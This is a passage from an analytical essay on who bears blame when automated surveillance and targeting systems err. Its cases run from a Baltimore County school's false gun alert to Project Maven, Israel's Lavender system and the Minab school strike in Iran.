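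Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller reply to Sparrow in *Just War and Robots' Killings* (2016) by pointing out that engineers design things to a tolerated rate of failure. If a machine fails more often than that, somebody has designed, approved or used it badly and deserves the blame. If it stays within the tolerance, a particular harm may be nobody's fault, just as a well-built bridge may fail in a freak storm. On this view, a blameless harm is a familiar misfortune and doesn't show a gap in responsibility.

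Whether a tolerance for error excuses anyone depends on who sets it and who bears the failures. An error rate may look acceptable for the whole population while the errors fall mostly on one group, as the false matches in Britain's national police database fell on black and Asian people. A tolerance that ignored this would excuse too much. Nor can a tolerance excuse anyone unless someone has measured the failures, and many of the forces and cities described earlier had not counted the people their systems missed.

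Daniel Tigard argues in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021) that responsibility comes in several forms, and that people can still demand answers when blame would be inappropriate. That seems right for explanations and compensation, but it is less comforting to someone who wants to know who wronged them.

#### Signing for it in advance

In *Bridging the Responsibility Gap in Automated Warfare* (2015), Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens proposed filling the gap by having a sufficiently senior person agree, before the machine is used, to take responsibility for whatever it does. In surveillance, a chief constable might agree in advance to take responsibility for every wrongful stop that a new system causes.

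If a chief knew they would have to answer for the errors, victims would know whom to approach, and the chief would have a reason to read the test results first. London's policy already calls for an authorising officer to decide that each facial recognition deployment is proportionate, but in doing so the officer does not accept responsibility for every false alert.

A signature can make someone liable for an error and oblige them to explain it, but it can't make them blameworthy if they had no way of preventing it. The chief can, however, be blamed for signing without evidence that the system works. The signed promise also needs consequences, such as automatic compensation, or it will be only a public statement.

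### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish worried that the wrong person would take the blame, rather than nobody, as Matthias had feared. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), she argues that the human operator of an automated system can take the blame for a failure they had little control over, protecting the technology and the company behind it. She compares this to the front of a car, which crumples in a crash to protect the people inside.

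One of her cases is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the crew suddenly had to fly by hand at high altitude, which they had rarely practised. Public discussion focused more on the pilots' mistakes than on how automation had left them with so little practice and then required them to take over just when flying became difficult.

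An operator who is at fault may be the only party prosecuted, even when investigators also fault the company. In 2018, an Uber test car driving itself in Arizona killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg. Investigators found that the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, had been looking at her phone, and they also criticised Uber's safety culture and its monitoring of drivers. Prosecutors did not charge the company. Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

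Surveillance companies often describe the human check as their main safeguard, as Flock did when it said that it trained officers to compare number plates. This design can be sensible, but it also means that whenever a software error leads to harm, a person has failed to catch it, and the company can blame that person.

### When is it fair to blame the operator?

Philosophers commonly hold that a person is to blame for a bad outcome only if they contributed to it and understood enough about what they were doing. For an operator who clears alerts, these two requirements amount to four practical conditions.

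First, operators need to know what an alert is based on and how often such alerts are wrong. The police who heard only that Kimberlee Williams had been "recognized" did not know this. Their ignorance is a weaker excuse because they could have asked who recognised her and how.

Operators also need to be able to see the mistake, and they are more likely to be able to when the system has misread a number plate than when it has flagged a lookalike.

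An operator who works an eight-hour shift without a break has nearly two and a half minutes for each alert if there are 200, and about seven seconds if there are 4,000. A supervisor who assigns 4,000 alerts has in effect decided that nobody will check them properly.

Lastly, operators need the authority to reject an alert. Even where a rule grants this authority, managers can undermine it, for example by reprimanding operators for every missed offender but never for a wrongful stop. Operators may also lack authority over records held by other organisations, as when police in Plymouth, Minnesota, could not correct the national record that had led them to Joel Feder.

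All four are matters of degree, and so is the blame. An operator's excuse often implies that someone else is at fault. If the operator had no time to check the alert, for example, whoever set the workload has to answer for that.

Gaube and colleagues warn that badly designed oversight can make people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the power to do so. They distinguish the overseer who can stop a single output from developers who look for patterns over weeks and officials who enforce the rules. This distinction helps allocate blame for patterns that no single reviewer could notice, such as unequal error rates between groups. Anyone with access to the totals should be accountable for failing to check them for such patterns.

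#### Feeling responsible for a crash

Operators' own sense of responsibility may not match these conditions. In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) had 274 people oversee a simulated delivery drone through ten emergencies, such as bad weather or a broken camera. The screen showed six possible actions. Depending on the group, software left all six available or greyed out all but four, two or one, supposedly because the others were unsafe. Participants had up to seven seconds to pick an action or reject them all.

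The safe action was available in each of the first nine emergencies, but in the tenth, every action led to a crash. Participants then rated how responsible they felt.

People with only one available action felt less responsible than everyone else. They also felt that they knew less and had contributed less to the crash. The groups with two, four and six options did not differ significantly. The group with one option decided fastest and most accurately, but cutting the number of options from six to four or two did not significantly improve accuracy.

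The effect on how people judged others is less clear. All groups assigned the developer similar responsibility. The abstract reports that judgments of the AI didn't change either, but the results section gives a significant difference between people with one option and people with six. The experiment therefore doesn't settle whether people shifted the responsibility they no longer felt onto the AI.

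On this evidence, an operator with two options, approving or dismissing an alert, will probably feel about as responsible as someone with six. That feeling can be misleading, because participants with several buttons felt more responsible for the crash than those with one, even though no participant could have saved the drone in the final emergency. An employer could exploit this by giving staff a choice that makes no difference. Faas and colleagues call such options pseudo-choices and argue that they should not satisfy a legal requirement for human oversight.

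The participants were mostly novices, and no real drone was at stake. Rejecting every action could not rescue the drone, and participants chose to do so in fewer than 2% of decisions. Dismissing a surveillance alert is a more meaningful choice, because doing nothing is often correct.

### A cancelled alert in Baltimore County

On the evening of 20 October 2025, Taki Allen, a 16-year-old pupil, was eating crisps with friends outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland. Omnilert's software, which searches the school cameras' footage for guns, flagged him. The company's monitoring staff looked at the alert and passed it on.

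Baltimore County Public Schools (2025) published a timeline of what happened next. The alert went out at 7:04 p.m. By 7:06, two school safety officials and a colleague from the county police had reviewed and cancelled it. At 7:17, the school's principal reported the same alert to the school's police officer, who called the local station. The first patrol officer arrived at 7:23, looking for a suspicious person with a weapon.

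Allen and three friends later filed a lawsuit alleging that officers pointed guns at them, ordered them to their knees, and handcuffed and searched them. Allen remembered about eight police cars, according to WMAR's *BCPS AI cleared of bias after chips bag triggers gun alert*.

In most of the failures described so far, a reviewer missed the machine's error. In this case, the designated reviewers caught it in two minutes, but the false positive still stood because nothing required the other people who had received the alert to follow their decision.

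#### What the inspector found

Maryland's Office of the Inspector General for Education investigated and reported the following month. The Banner reports that fifteen people had received the alert, five from the school system and ten from the police. Under the school system's rules, only trained safety staff could validate or cancel an alert. Principals and other administrators received it only for information.

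The principal opened the alert from a text message, watched the video and paused it to enlarge the picture. The inspector found that someone who did this on a phone could easily overlook the separate message cancelling the alert. The principal told investigators she noticed the cancellation only after police had cleared the school grounds.

Bureau of AI's *Canceled AI Gun Alert Still Brought Armed Police* describes the inspector's finding as a failure of delegation, because the school's procedures did not stop the principal from acting on an alert that others were responsible for judging. It adds that she had apparently never been trained on the system. School officials told the inspector that principals had been trained in person before the software went live, but they supplied no attendance records. The Banner reports that nobody had received individual training.

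The principal reportedly texted the school's officer that the object was "maybe not" a gun. Any doubt she expressed did not reach the armed patrol officers, who set out in response to a report of a person with a weapon.

The inspector also found that the software had shown no bias, since it analyses moving objects and does not use race or gender. This rules out one kind of bias, but the software could still make more mistakes about some groups, and checking that would require counting its false alerts for each group. The finding also does not address the possibility, raised by Allen's grandfather, that the principal might not have called the police about white pupils.

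#### How unreliable were the alerts?

The lawsuit alleges that more than 99% of the alerts in the county's schools were false. Matthews (2026), in *What is Omnilalert?*, gives the inspector's more careful figures. Omnilert's monitoring removed 96% of the objects the software first flagged. Fewer than 1% of the alerts it sent on to the schools over two years required anyone to notify the police. At those rates, 10,000 flagged objects would lead to 400 alerts and fewer than four calls to the police.

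Some of the remaining alerts were not errors, because they showed replica weapons or objects that deserved a closer look. But a school that skipped its own review and sent every alert straight to the police would call them unnecessarily more than 99 times in 100.

#### Who was to blame?

This was an example of what the political theorist Dennis Thompson called the problem of many hands, in which so many people contribute to an outcome that each contribution looks too small to deserve much blame. It was not a responsibility gap of the kind Matthias described, because some mistakes by the software were to be expected and people can be named for nearly every step after the mistake.

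The safety officials had the knowledge, time and authority to judge the alert, and they judged it correctly. The principal is partly responsible because she had some doubt about the object and had 11 minutes after the cancellation to telephone them. But she was using a confusing display, apparently without training, and a working procedure would have prevented her from restarting a cancelled alert. The school system that bought and ran the software is responsible for those failures, and Omnilert shares responsibility for the display.

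The police also had a chance to stop the error, since ten of their people received the alert. The lawsuit alleges that no officer who knew about the cancellation intervened, and that none of those who went to the school had looked at the footage.

Blaming the principal alone would make her a moral crumple zone, in Elish's sense, and the next principal would still receive alerts by text message. The inspector recommended sending alerts to fewer people, using Omnilert's app instead of text messages, and training staff twice a year. The school system accepted the recommendations and retrained its administrators.

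#### Can the students sue the company?

The students filed their lawsuit on 17 November 2026. The defendants are Omnilert, the county, its board of education, and individual school and police officials, according to *Omnilert*, a page by the Lawyers' Committee, the civil rights group that represents the students. The students accuse the police of an unlawful stop and search, school officials of failing to set up adequate procedures, and Omnilert of negligence. *Students sue Baltimore County schools after AI weapons detection mistook chips for* (Griffith, 2026) quotes their complaint that officials "unleashed this technology on their own students with no standards or protocols" against false alerts.

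*A Maryland lawsuit tests whether AI gun detection companies can be held* (Eberhart, 2026) presents the case as a test of whether the makers of such software are liable for false alarms. Omnilert maintains that its system worked as designed because it detected a possible threat and sent it for human review. The company can also point out that school officials had corrected the mistake before anyone called the police.

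This is a reasonable defence against the complaint that the software confused a crisp packet with a gun, because every detector produces some false alerts. It is weaker against the complaint about cancellations. A company whose product relies on human review should expect reviewers to cancel alerts and make sure everyone can see when they have. No court has yet ruled on any of this.

Omnilert faces the opposite accusation in Nashville, Tennessee. Matthews reports that a student injured in a fatal shooting at Antioch High School in January 2025 is suing the company and the firm that installed its system, alleging that the software failed to detect the gunman's weapon. The two cases show how liability could affect the threshold for an alert. A company liable only for missed guns would have a reason to flag almost anything and leave schools to sort out the false alarms, while one liable only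 for false alarms would have a reason to flag too little.

The students want damages and a court order stopping the county from using the software until the county has proper procedures. The Lawyers' Committee recommends recording cancellations automatically in the police dispatch system, making dispatchers check an alert's status before they send anyone, and requiring the designated reviewers to agree before anybody overrides a cancellation. These rules would prevent some errors. They would also make blame fairer when an error does happen, because each person would have known what they had to check.

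### Leaving the algorithm out of the record

People can assign responsibility only if they know that software was involved. In one French railway case, the official record named the operator but not the algorithm.

There is a legal logic to leaving the alert out of the record. If the law treats the alert as a mere prompt, the operator's own observation is the basis for whatever follows, and the operator is the proper witness. But anyone who reads the record later will think a person happened to notice something. A suspect's lawyer would have no reason to ask how often the software is wrong, and an official evaluating the system could not trace its mistakes. If the alert had misled the operator, the error would appear to be entirely the operator's.

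A better record would include the time and type of the alert, what the operator saw when they checked it, and why they acted. This takes a few lines, and the system could fill in much of it automatically.

### What the law asks of the human

France's 2023 law on the Olympic experiment required people to keep the software under their control at all times. It also prohibited basing an individual decision or a prosecution on an alert alone. The experiment has ended, but the government's bill for the 2030 Winter Olympics proposed to revive it until the end of 2027.

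The French rule prohibits acting on the alert alone but does not define how much more an operator has to do. Looking at the screen for two seconds and agreeing might be enough.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act is more detailed. It requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, disregard or reverse its output, stop it, and stay aware of automation bias. Article 26 adds that the organisation using the system must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and must support them. Together these provisions largely match the conditions for fair blame, and they assign most of the work to the developer and the organisation using the system.

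These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026 to the systems that the Act lists by use, including remote facial recognition. The European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, and the European Parliament and national governments agreed on 2 December 2027 as the new date. The Act does not apply to police in London or schools in Maryland. Even where it applies, software that detects guns or abandoned bags does not clearly fall into any of its high-risk categories, so Article 14 might not help an operator in the position of Kenwood's principal.

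#### Two people for a face match

For remote biometric identification, Article 14 forbids anyone to act on a match unless at least two competent people have separately verified it. Suppose each reviewer wrongly approves 40% of false matches. Both will approve 16% if their mistakes are independent, but the figure could stay close to 40% if they struggle with the same lookalikes. The second check also rejects some true matches. If two independent reviewers each approve 90% of true matches, both will approve 81%.

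The word "separately" matters a great deal because two people who compare the same photographs are not very independent, as in the face-match arrests. The second may check less carefully after learning that the first has approved the match.

The rule also has a large exception. EU or national law can set it aside for policing, migration, border control and asylum if lawmakers consider it disproportionate. These are the settings where a false match is most likely to lead to arrest or detention.

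### Does human oversight excuse bad software?

Ben Green thinks rules requiring human oversight can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies that required some human role in official decisions. Some restricted decisions made by software alone, some required that officials keep their discretion, and others required that human involvement be meaningful.

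Green's first objection is that people mostly cannot do what these policies require, for the reasons given in the earlier evidence on reviewers. His second is that the policies make flawed systems look acceptable. A government can justify an unreliable algorithm it could not otherwise defend by promising that an official will check every result. When something goes wrong, this promise also shifts the blame from the people who adopted the algorithm to the official who was supposed to catch its mistake.

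The Home Office's defence of the national face database, that trained staff check every possible match, fits this description well.

Other cases suggest that the first objection does not hold in general. Roseville's staff reported catching every misread number plate, and Baltimore County's safety officials recognised the crisp packet almost at once. Human review can work where the error is visible and the reviewer has time. Removing the requirement for human review would not improve the software, and a police force might then act on every alert. Green's argument is strongest against the view that a human check is enough.

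He wants the burden to fall on the institution, though he does not propose full automation. Before adopting a system, an agency would have to justify using an algorithm for the decision at all and provide evidence that the proposed form of oversight works. The public or its representatives would then review that case and could reject it.

In Baltimore County, such a review might have included a rehearsal in which staff sent a false alert, cancelled it, and waited 15 minutes to see whether anyone still called the police.

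## How do armed forces divide the work between analysts and software?

Like town control rooms, armed forces record far more than their analysts can review, and they have tried manual, partly automated and autonomous systems. A false positive that nobody catches can get a family killed, so it matters who or what picked the target and how anyone checked that choice.

### From sensor to strike

American doctrine divides an attack into six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. Suppose a drone films a lorry on a desert road. A person or program has to notice the lorry (find), then establish what it is and exactly where it is (fix). The lorry has to stay in view (track), or the missile may hit a different one. A commander decides whether to attack, with which weapon and at what risk to people nearby (target). A crew fires (engage). Afterwards, analysts work out what the weapon hit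 and whom it killed (assess).

The first five steps correspond roughly to collecting, filtering, judging and acting. Assessment is an extra step, similar to counting errors, which many police forces never did.

Armies go through these steps at two speeds. In a planned attack, analysts may identify a building years ahead and record it in a database, and a commander approves it shortly before the war begins. This gives people time to check the target, but the facts can change while the entry sits in the database. In a dynamic attack, the target appears during the operation and the whole sequence may take minutes, so the information is fresh but people have little time to think about it.

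### Eight hours of watching in Kabul

On 29 August 2021, an American drone fired a missile at a white Toyota Corolla in a courtyard in Kabul. It killed Zemari Ahmadi, who worked for an American aid organisation, and nine members of his family, seven of them children. Three days earlier, a suicide bomber at the city's airport had killed 13 American service members and about 170 Afghans. The American military had intelligence that the Islamic State group was planning another attack using a white Corolla.

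Analysts and drone crews followed Ahmadi's car for about eight hours. They saw him stop at a building they associated with the group and saw men load heavy containers into the car. After the strike, the Pentagon announced that it had prevented an imminent attack. Matthieu Aikins and colleagues at the New York Times showed that the containers probably held water, which Ahmadi was taking home. On 17 September, General Kenneth McKenzie, who commanded American forces in the region, called the strike a tragic mistake.

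Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force's inspector general, investigated the strike and reported that November that he had found no violation of the law of war. He blamed errors in carrying out the strike, together with breakdowns in communication and confirmation bias, the tendency to read new evidence as support for what one already believes. For example, the analysts were on the lookout for a computer bag because of the airport bombing, and they saw someone hand one over, but it was an ordinary computer bag.

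Said also found that the video showed a child at the scene two minutes before the launch, which he said was easy to miss unless one was looking for it. He recommended assigning someone to challenge the team's conclusion before a strike and improving how the people involved shared information.

The Kabul case fits poorly with the usual argument that human watchers have too much to watch and pay too little attention. The analysts gave one car more attention than most CCTV operators give to anything, and they were not overloaded with screens. They misjudged what a man was doing, and this is the kind of judgment that Macnish wants to leave to people. Software that flagged the car would probably have made no difference, because the analysts had already found it.

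An earlier attack, in February 2010, shows how one person's expectations can override another's observation. A Predator drone crew in Nevada followed three vehicles in Afghanistan's Uruzgan province for several hours while analysts in Florida watched the same video. When the analysts reported children, the crew disputed it, and the children became "adolescents" in later messages. Helicopters then attacked the vehicles and killed as many as 23 civilians. The army's investigator, Major General Timothy McHale, blamed the crew's inaccurate and unprofessional reporting, among other failures.

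The sixth step also went wrong in Kabul, though for a different reason. Azmat Khan of the New York Times obtained part of the investigation file in 2023. It showed that analysts reported possible civilian deaths within minutes of the strike and assessed within three hours that it had killed at least three children. The military kept defending the strike for more than two weeks.

### Project Maven

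In April 2017, Robert Work, then the deputy defence secretary, created a team to speed up the Pentagon's use of machine learning. Its first project, which became known as Project Maven, was software to detect and classify objects in drone video from the war against Islamic State. The first version was meant to recognise 38 classes of object. Colonel Drew Cukor, who ran the project, hoped that one analyst could eventually do two or three times as much work.

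That was partial automation of the first two steps. Google supplied some of the early software but let its contract lapse after thousands of employees protested. The Maven Smart System, built mainly by the company Palantir, now covers much more of the sequence:

- **Find:** software marks possible vehicles, launchers and buildings in satellite pictures and drone video, and combines them with other intelligence on one map.
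- **Identify:** it labels each object, and an analyst accepts or rejects the label.
- **Track:** it updates the map as new data arrives.
- **Decide:** it supplies coordinates and an order of priority, and a commander approves or refuses the target.
- **Attack:** it passes an approved target to a unit, whose crew fires.
- **Assess:** it helps to evaluate the result.

#### How accurate is it?

The best public comparison of analysts and software is in Katrina Manson's *AI Warfare Is Already Here* (Bloomberg, 2024). In the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, which had tested the Maven software for years, human analysts correctly identified a tank 84% of the time. Maven did so about 60% of the time, and less than 30% in snow.

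These figures are from early 2024, and the software has changed since then. The figures also don't separate false negatives, such as a tank the software missed, from false positives, such as a tractor it classified as a tank, an error that could get a farmer killed.

The corps wanted Maven mainly for its speed. One member of the targeting staff told Manson that with the system he could approve up to 80 targets an hour, or one every 45 seconds, compared with 30 an hour without it. He described the work as "Accept. Accept. Accept." Emelia Probasco reports in *Building the Tech Coalition* (2024) that a targeting cell of about 20 people using Maven could match the output of one that had needed more than 2,000 in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Neither comparison shows how many of the approved targets were wrong.

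If Maven is less accurate than an analyst at recognising a tank, the analyst's check is useful for the same reason that SNCF's operators were useful for recognising a cleaner's bucket. But the gain in speed comes largely from spending less time on that check.

#### Maven in the Iran campaign

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. By 11 March, American forces had hit 5,500 targets, or about 460 a day, according to the Washington Post's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026). Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command (CENTCOM), which ran the American campaign, confirmed that the command was using "a variety of advanced AI tools" to sift through data. He said some processes that used to take hours or days now took seconds, and that people would always make the final decision on what to shoot.

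The more specific claims come from anonymous sources, who told the Washington Post that Maven suggested targets, gave their coordinates and ranked them by importance while the United States was planning the campaign, and that AI tools evaluated strikes afterwards. The American version of Maven runs partly on Claude, a language model made by Anthropic. The New York Times (2026) describes a more limited role for Claude, which it says works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest but does not directly create targets. Anthropic and Palantir declined to comment to the Post.

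Whether a point of interest becomes a target depends on what people do next. Under the normal American procedure, as a former senior defence official described it, somebody nominates a target, legal advisers review it, and a commander, usually a three-star general or admiral, approves it. The procedure is the same whether or not software suggested the target. Approving all 5,500 targets during the fighting would have meant approving one about every three minutes, day and night. Commanders had approved many in advance, but those older targets raised a different problem, which became clear at Minab.

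### Gospel and Lavender

Israel's army has confirmed that it uses a system called the Gospel (*Habsora* in Hebrew), which recommends targets such as buildings. Aviv Kochavi, who led the army until January 2023, said in an interview that year that the army had once produced about 50 targets a year in Gaza. During the 2021 war, a new unit using AI produced 100 a day, and the army attacked half of them.

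In November 2023, the Israeli army described its aim for the Gospel as "a complete match" between the machine's recommendation and a person's identification. If analysts reach their own conclusions first, a complete match would mean that the software is as good as they are, but the same result would occur if they approved every recommendation.

The other system, Lavender, rates people. Most public information about it comes from *"Lavender": The AI machine directing Israel's bombing spree in Gaza* (2024), by the journalist Yuval Abraham, published by +972 Magazine and Local Call. Six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war told Abraham anonymously that Lavender gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to belong to the armed wing of Hamas or Islamic Jihad. It was trained on data about known members, and the signs it used included being in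 a WhatsApp group with a known member and changing phones often.

| Reported claim | Figure |
|---|---|
| People marked as suspected militants at the peak | Up to 37,000 |
| Share marked wrongly, from a check of several hundred | About 10% |
| Time one officer spent on each person | About 20 seconds |

According to these officers, that check persuaded the army, about two weeks into the war, to let them use Lavender's lists without examining the underlying intelligence each time. One said he spent his 20 seconds mainly confirming that the target was a man. Since the armed groups had no women in their ranks, a woman on the list had to be a mistake. The sources said Lavender could also confuse fighters with male police officers or with men who had been given a militant's old phone, and confirming the target's sex would not catch those mistakes.

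At 20 seconds per name, one officer could go through 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or five working weeks. If one in ten was wrong, about 3,700 people should not have been on the list. This is not a count of people the army killed by mistake, since it did not attack everyone on the list and sometimes hit people who were not at the recorded place. The figure also excludes civilians who died near the intended targets.

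The 10% figure is uncertain because it depends on the score at which someone counts as a suspect. One officer said that on days without enough targets, they attacked people with lower scores. People just below a threshold have weaker links to the armed groups than those above it, so a check made at the old threshold would understate the errors at the new one. The sources also said that the army saved time by skipping damage assessments after strikes on low-ranking suspects. If so, it missed its best chance to find out how often it had been wrong.

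#### What the army says

The Israeli army denied the central claim, saying that it does not use AI to identify "terrorist operatives" or to predict whether somebody is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence about members of armed groups, not a list of people it may attack. It added that its rules require analysts to examine each target independently.

The two accounts agree that software compiled information about people and that officers approved the strikes, but they disagree about whether the officers really examined the information. The Guardian published the testimony at the same time, but it came from the same six people Abraham had interviewed, so it was not independent confirmation. The officers' testimony should be taken seriously because they described their own work and broadly agreed with one another. Neither they nor the army published records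 showing how long the checks took.

There is stronger support for a related claim by Abraham's sources, that the army allowed 15 or 20 civilian deaths in a strike on a low-ranking suspect. In December 2024, Patrick Kingsley and colleagues at the New York Times reported that an order from the first day of the war let mid-ranking officers risk the lives of up to 20 civilians in a strike. They had interviewed more than 100 soldiers and officials and read military records. The army acknowledged it had changed its rules but said it acted lawfully.

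If the officers' account is right, Lavender was nominally partly automated but close to fully automated in practice, at least in identifying people. The officers were also blinkered operators, because the list determined whom they looked at and they saw a score without the reasons behind it.

### Weapons that pick their own targets

Some weapons have carried out the whole sequence by themselves for decades. The US Navy says its Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that protects ships from missiles, can search for, detect, evaluate, track and fire at targets, then assess the result, all autonomously. In January 2024, the destroyer USS Gravely used one in the Red Sea to shoot down a missile fired by Yemen's Houthi movement after the missile had come within about a mile of the ship. At that distance, a person would have had only seconds to approve the shot.

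A fast object flying straight at a warship is about as easy to define as a car exceeding a speed limit, so weapons that target such objects resemble speed cameras more than Lavender. They still make mistakes. American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18 during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, killing three airmen. The Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory panel, reported in 2005 that the Patriot's operation was largely automatic and that its operators had learned to trust the software. It also noted that there had been far more friendly aircraft than enemy missiles in the sky, which is a base-rate problem.

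Sentry guns are reputed to be autonomous, but this is hard to confirm. In 2010, South Korea tested Samsung's SGR-A1, a machine gun with cameras that detect people, near its border with North Korea. Some accounts describe an automatic firing mode, but a company spokesman told the newspaper Stars and Stripes that the guns could not fire at what they detected unless a person gave the order. That would make them partly automated.

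#### Did a drone hunt people in Libya?

A 2021 report by a United Nations panel of experts led to headlines about the first killing by an autonomous robot. It described a March 2020 attack in Libya in which pro-government forces pursued retreating fighters with weapons including the Kargu-2, a small Turkish attack drone. The panel wrote that these weapons were programmed to attack without a data link to an operator.

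The panel's report is evidence that somebody used a drone said to be capable of autonomous attack, a weaker claim than the headlines made. The panel did not say that a Kargu-2 had picked a target on its own in that attack, or that one had killed anybody. STM, the drone's manufacturer, says it attacks only when an operator tells it to.

#### Ukraine

Jamming has pushed both sides in Ukraine towards autonomy, because a drone that needs a pilot is useless once it loses its radio link. The most common answer is terminal guidance. A pilot finds and identifies a target, decides to attack it and selects it on the screen. Software then tracks the target and steers the drone through the last few hundred metres of the attack. In *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (2025), Kateryna Bondar reports that such software can raise the share of drones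 that hit their target from 10–20% to 70–80%.

There are also claims of full automation. In 2023, the Ukrainian company Saker told New Scientist that its Scout drone had carried out attacks on a small scale without a human operator. Saker said the drone could recognise 64 types of Russian military equipment. In June 2025, Ukraine's security service said that some of the drones it sent against Russian airbases had lost their signal and used AI to finish the mission, following a planned route to aircraft already designated as targets. The same month, Ukrainian military intelligence reported that a Russian drone, the V2U, could search for and select targets itself.

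The first of these claims came from a company selling the drone, the second from a service praising its own operation, and the third from an enemy. They are plausible, because a drone does not need exotic technology to recognise a tank and fly into it. But outsiders can rarely tell whether a pilot or a program chose the target, because the wreck looks much the same either way. The word "autonomous" can also mislead, as in the airbase attack, where people had chosen the targets long before the drones lost contact.

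| Step | Kabul, 2021 | Maven | Lavender, as the officers described it | Phalanx in automatic mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find | Analysts | Software and analysts | Software | Software |
| Identify | Analysts | Software, then an analyst | Software, with a brief check | Software |
| Track | Drone crews | Software and analysts | Other software | Software |
| Decide | Commander | Commander | Officers | Software |
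| Attack | Drone crew | Crew | Aircrew | Software |
| Assess | Analysts | Software and analysts | Often nobody | Software |

### The school in Minab

On the first morning of the Iran war, at least one American missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran, while parents were arriving to take their children home. Amnesty International puts the death toll at 156, including more than 120 children. A UN fact-finding mission counted 157 dead, 123 of them children (Shalev, 2026, *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran*). Figures attributed to Iranian state media range from 168 to more than 180.

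The school stood beside a compound of Iran's Revolutionary Guard and had once been part of it. Satellite pictures examined by the Washington Post show that a wall had separated the two since 2015, that the school had its own entrances by early 2016, and that a play area was visible on Google Earth by 2017.

#### Was it an accident of aim?

The school building seems to have been the intended point of impact. The UN mission reached that conclusion and found that neither a stray missile nor an attack on the compound next door explained the damage, according to the Associated Press' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*. Amnesty found that guided weapons also struck 12 structures in the compound, which would fit a plan that treated the school as another military building.

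People familiar with the strike told the Post that the school was on an American target list. One said it was listed as a factory and approved for attack. Another said an arms depot in the same area was on the list, but did not know whether the missile had missed the depot or officials had mistaken the school for it. An American official thought the cause was probably an intelligence error about the location.

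The White House rejected the UN report, and the State Department said it gave the report's findings no credibility. The administration has not directly accepted responsibility. But within two weeks of the strike, American officials told several news organisations that the military's preliminary inquiry pointed to the United States.

#### Old data and ignored warnings

The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) keeps a database of thousands of possible targets abroad. Each has a number and an agency responsible for keeping its entry up to date. A person familiar with the process told the Post that either the DIA or CENTCOM's intelligence staff was probably responsible for the school's entry, and that the volume of data could have overwhelmed them. Nobody has publicly explained why the entry was still wrong more than ten years after the wall went up.

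The Pentagon's platform for developing targets had built-in alerts that repeatedly prompted users to re-verify old intelligence, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026), which summarises CNN's reporting. Senior commanders bypassed alerts that intelligence on possible targets in Iran was severely out of date, according to CNN journalist Cohen in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence*. Two of his sources said that the commanders did so for "expediency", in the rush to supply targets at the start of the war, and that this contributed directly to the attack on the school in Minab.

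If that is accurate, the failure was the opposite of automation bias, because people overrode the software's correct warning that the information was unreliable. This may have seemed sensible at the time, for example if so many entries carried the warning that checking them all would have delayed the war. That is a guess, but staff at the Cannes film festival also left thousands of alerts unprocessed when there were too many to check.

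The later human checks seem to have added little. If a target's file wrongly identifies a building as a Revolutionary Guard site, a lawyer or commander may well find the strike lawful and approve it, however carefully they read the file. The police in Plymouth, Minnesota, made the same kind of mistake when they checked a number plate against the database that had produced the alert. A recent satellite picture of the building would have been an independent check. Three people familiar with American vetting told the Post that older targets may not have had an updated review because of the campaign's speed and scale.

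Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argues that relying on outdated intelligence shows that the United States failed to take all feasible precautions.

#### What part did AI play?

In *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push*, Livingstone (2026) reports that a Ukrainian drone developer called the strike an example of a familiar danger of semi-autonomous warfare. The developer may be right, but the official evidence made public does not establish this. Maven reportedly suggested and ranked targets for the campaign, but that does not show that it suggested this one. The New York Times reported in March that investigators had examined whether AI models or other data-processing software were to blame.

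The school could have ended up on the target list in at least two ways. Analysts may have listed the building years ago, when it still belonged to the naval base, and the entry may have stayed there. The former senior official who spoke to the Post thought this likely, and warned against assuming that Maven or generative AI was involved. In that case, software might have ranked an old target or helped set a pace that left no time for checks, without misidentifying the school. Alternatively, planners may have added the building in the weeks before the war, when they added hundreds of new locations, and software working from old data may have suggested it.

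Better image recognition would help in the second case only if the software had recent images. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first led Project Maven, told the Post that supplying a model with current and accurate data had always been the biggest challenge.

#### An assessment that stopped halfway

The military normally assesses a notable strike in three phases. The first two establish whether the weapon hit and damaged its target. In the third, analysts, usually from the DIA, review all the available intelligence on what happened. In this case, analysts finished the first two phases within a week, but Cohen's sources said that nobody had ordered the third by early July. One American official replied that a separate investigation by an officer from outside CENTCOM was meant to replace it.

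That officer reportedly submitted a report in April, and CENTCOM kept it. The official explained that the failures went back years and needed further examination. Cohen's sources objected that only a handful of officers could see the investigators' findings, which commanders still attacking Iran could have used to avoid another mistake.

In early July, the Associated Press (2026) reported that there was still no final account more than 120 days after the strike, though the military had evidence almost immediately that the site had been hit. *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) reports that members of Congress publicly demanded the findings on 13 July. President Trump said he didn't think there could be a conclusive report.

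By mid-September, the Pentagon had not released its findings. It had not said who approved the school as a target, whether Maven had ranked it, whether Israeli intelligence had helped put it on the target list, or whether anyone in the approval chain had looked at an image taken after the wall was built.

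## Does the case for a mixed system hold when the result is an attack?

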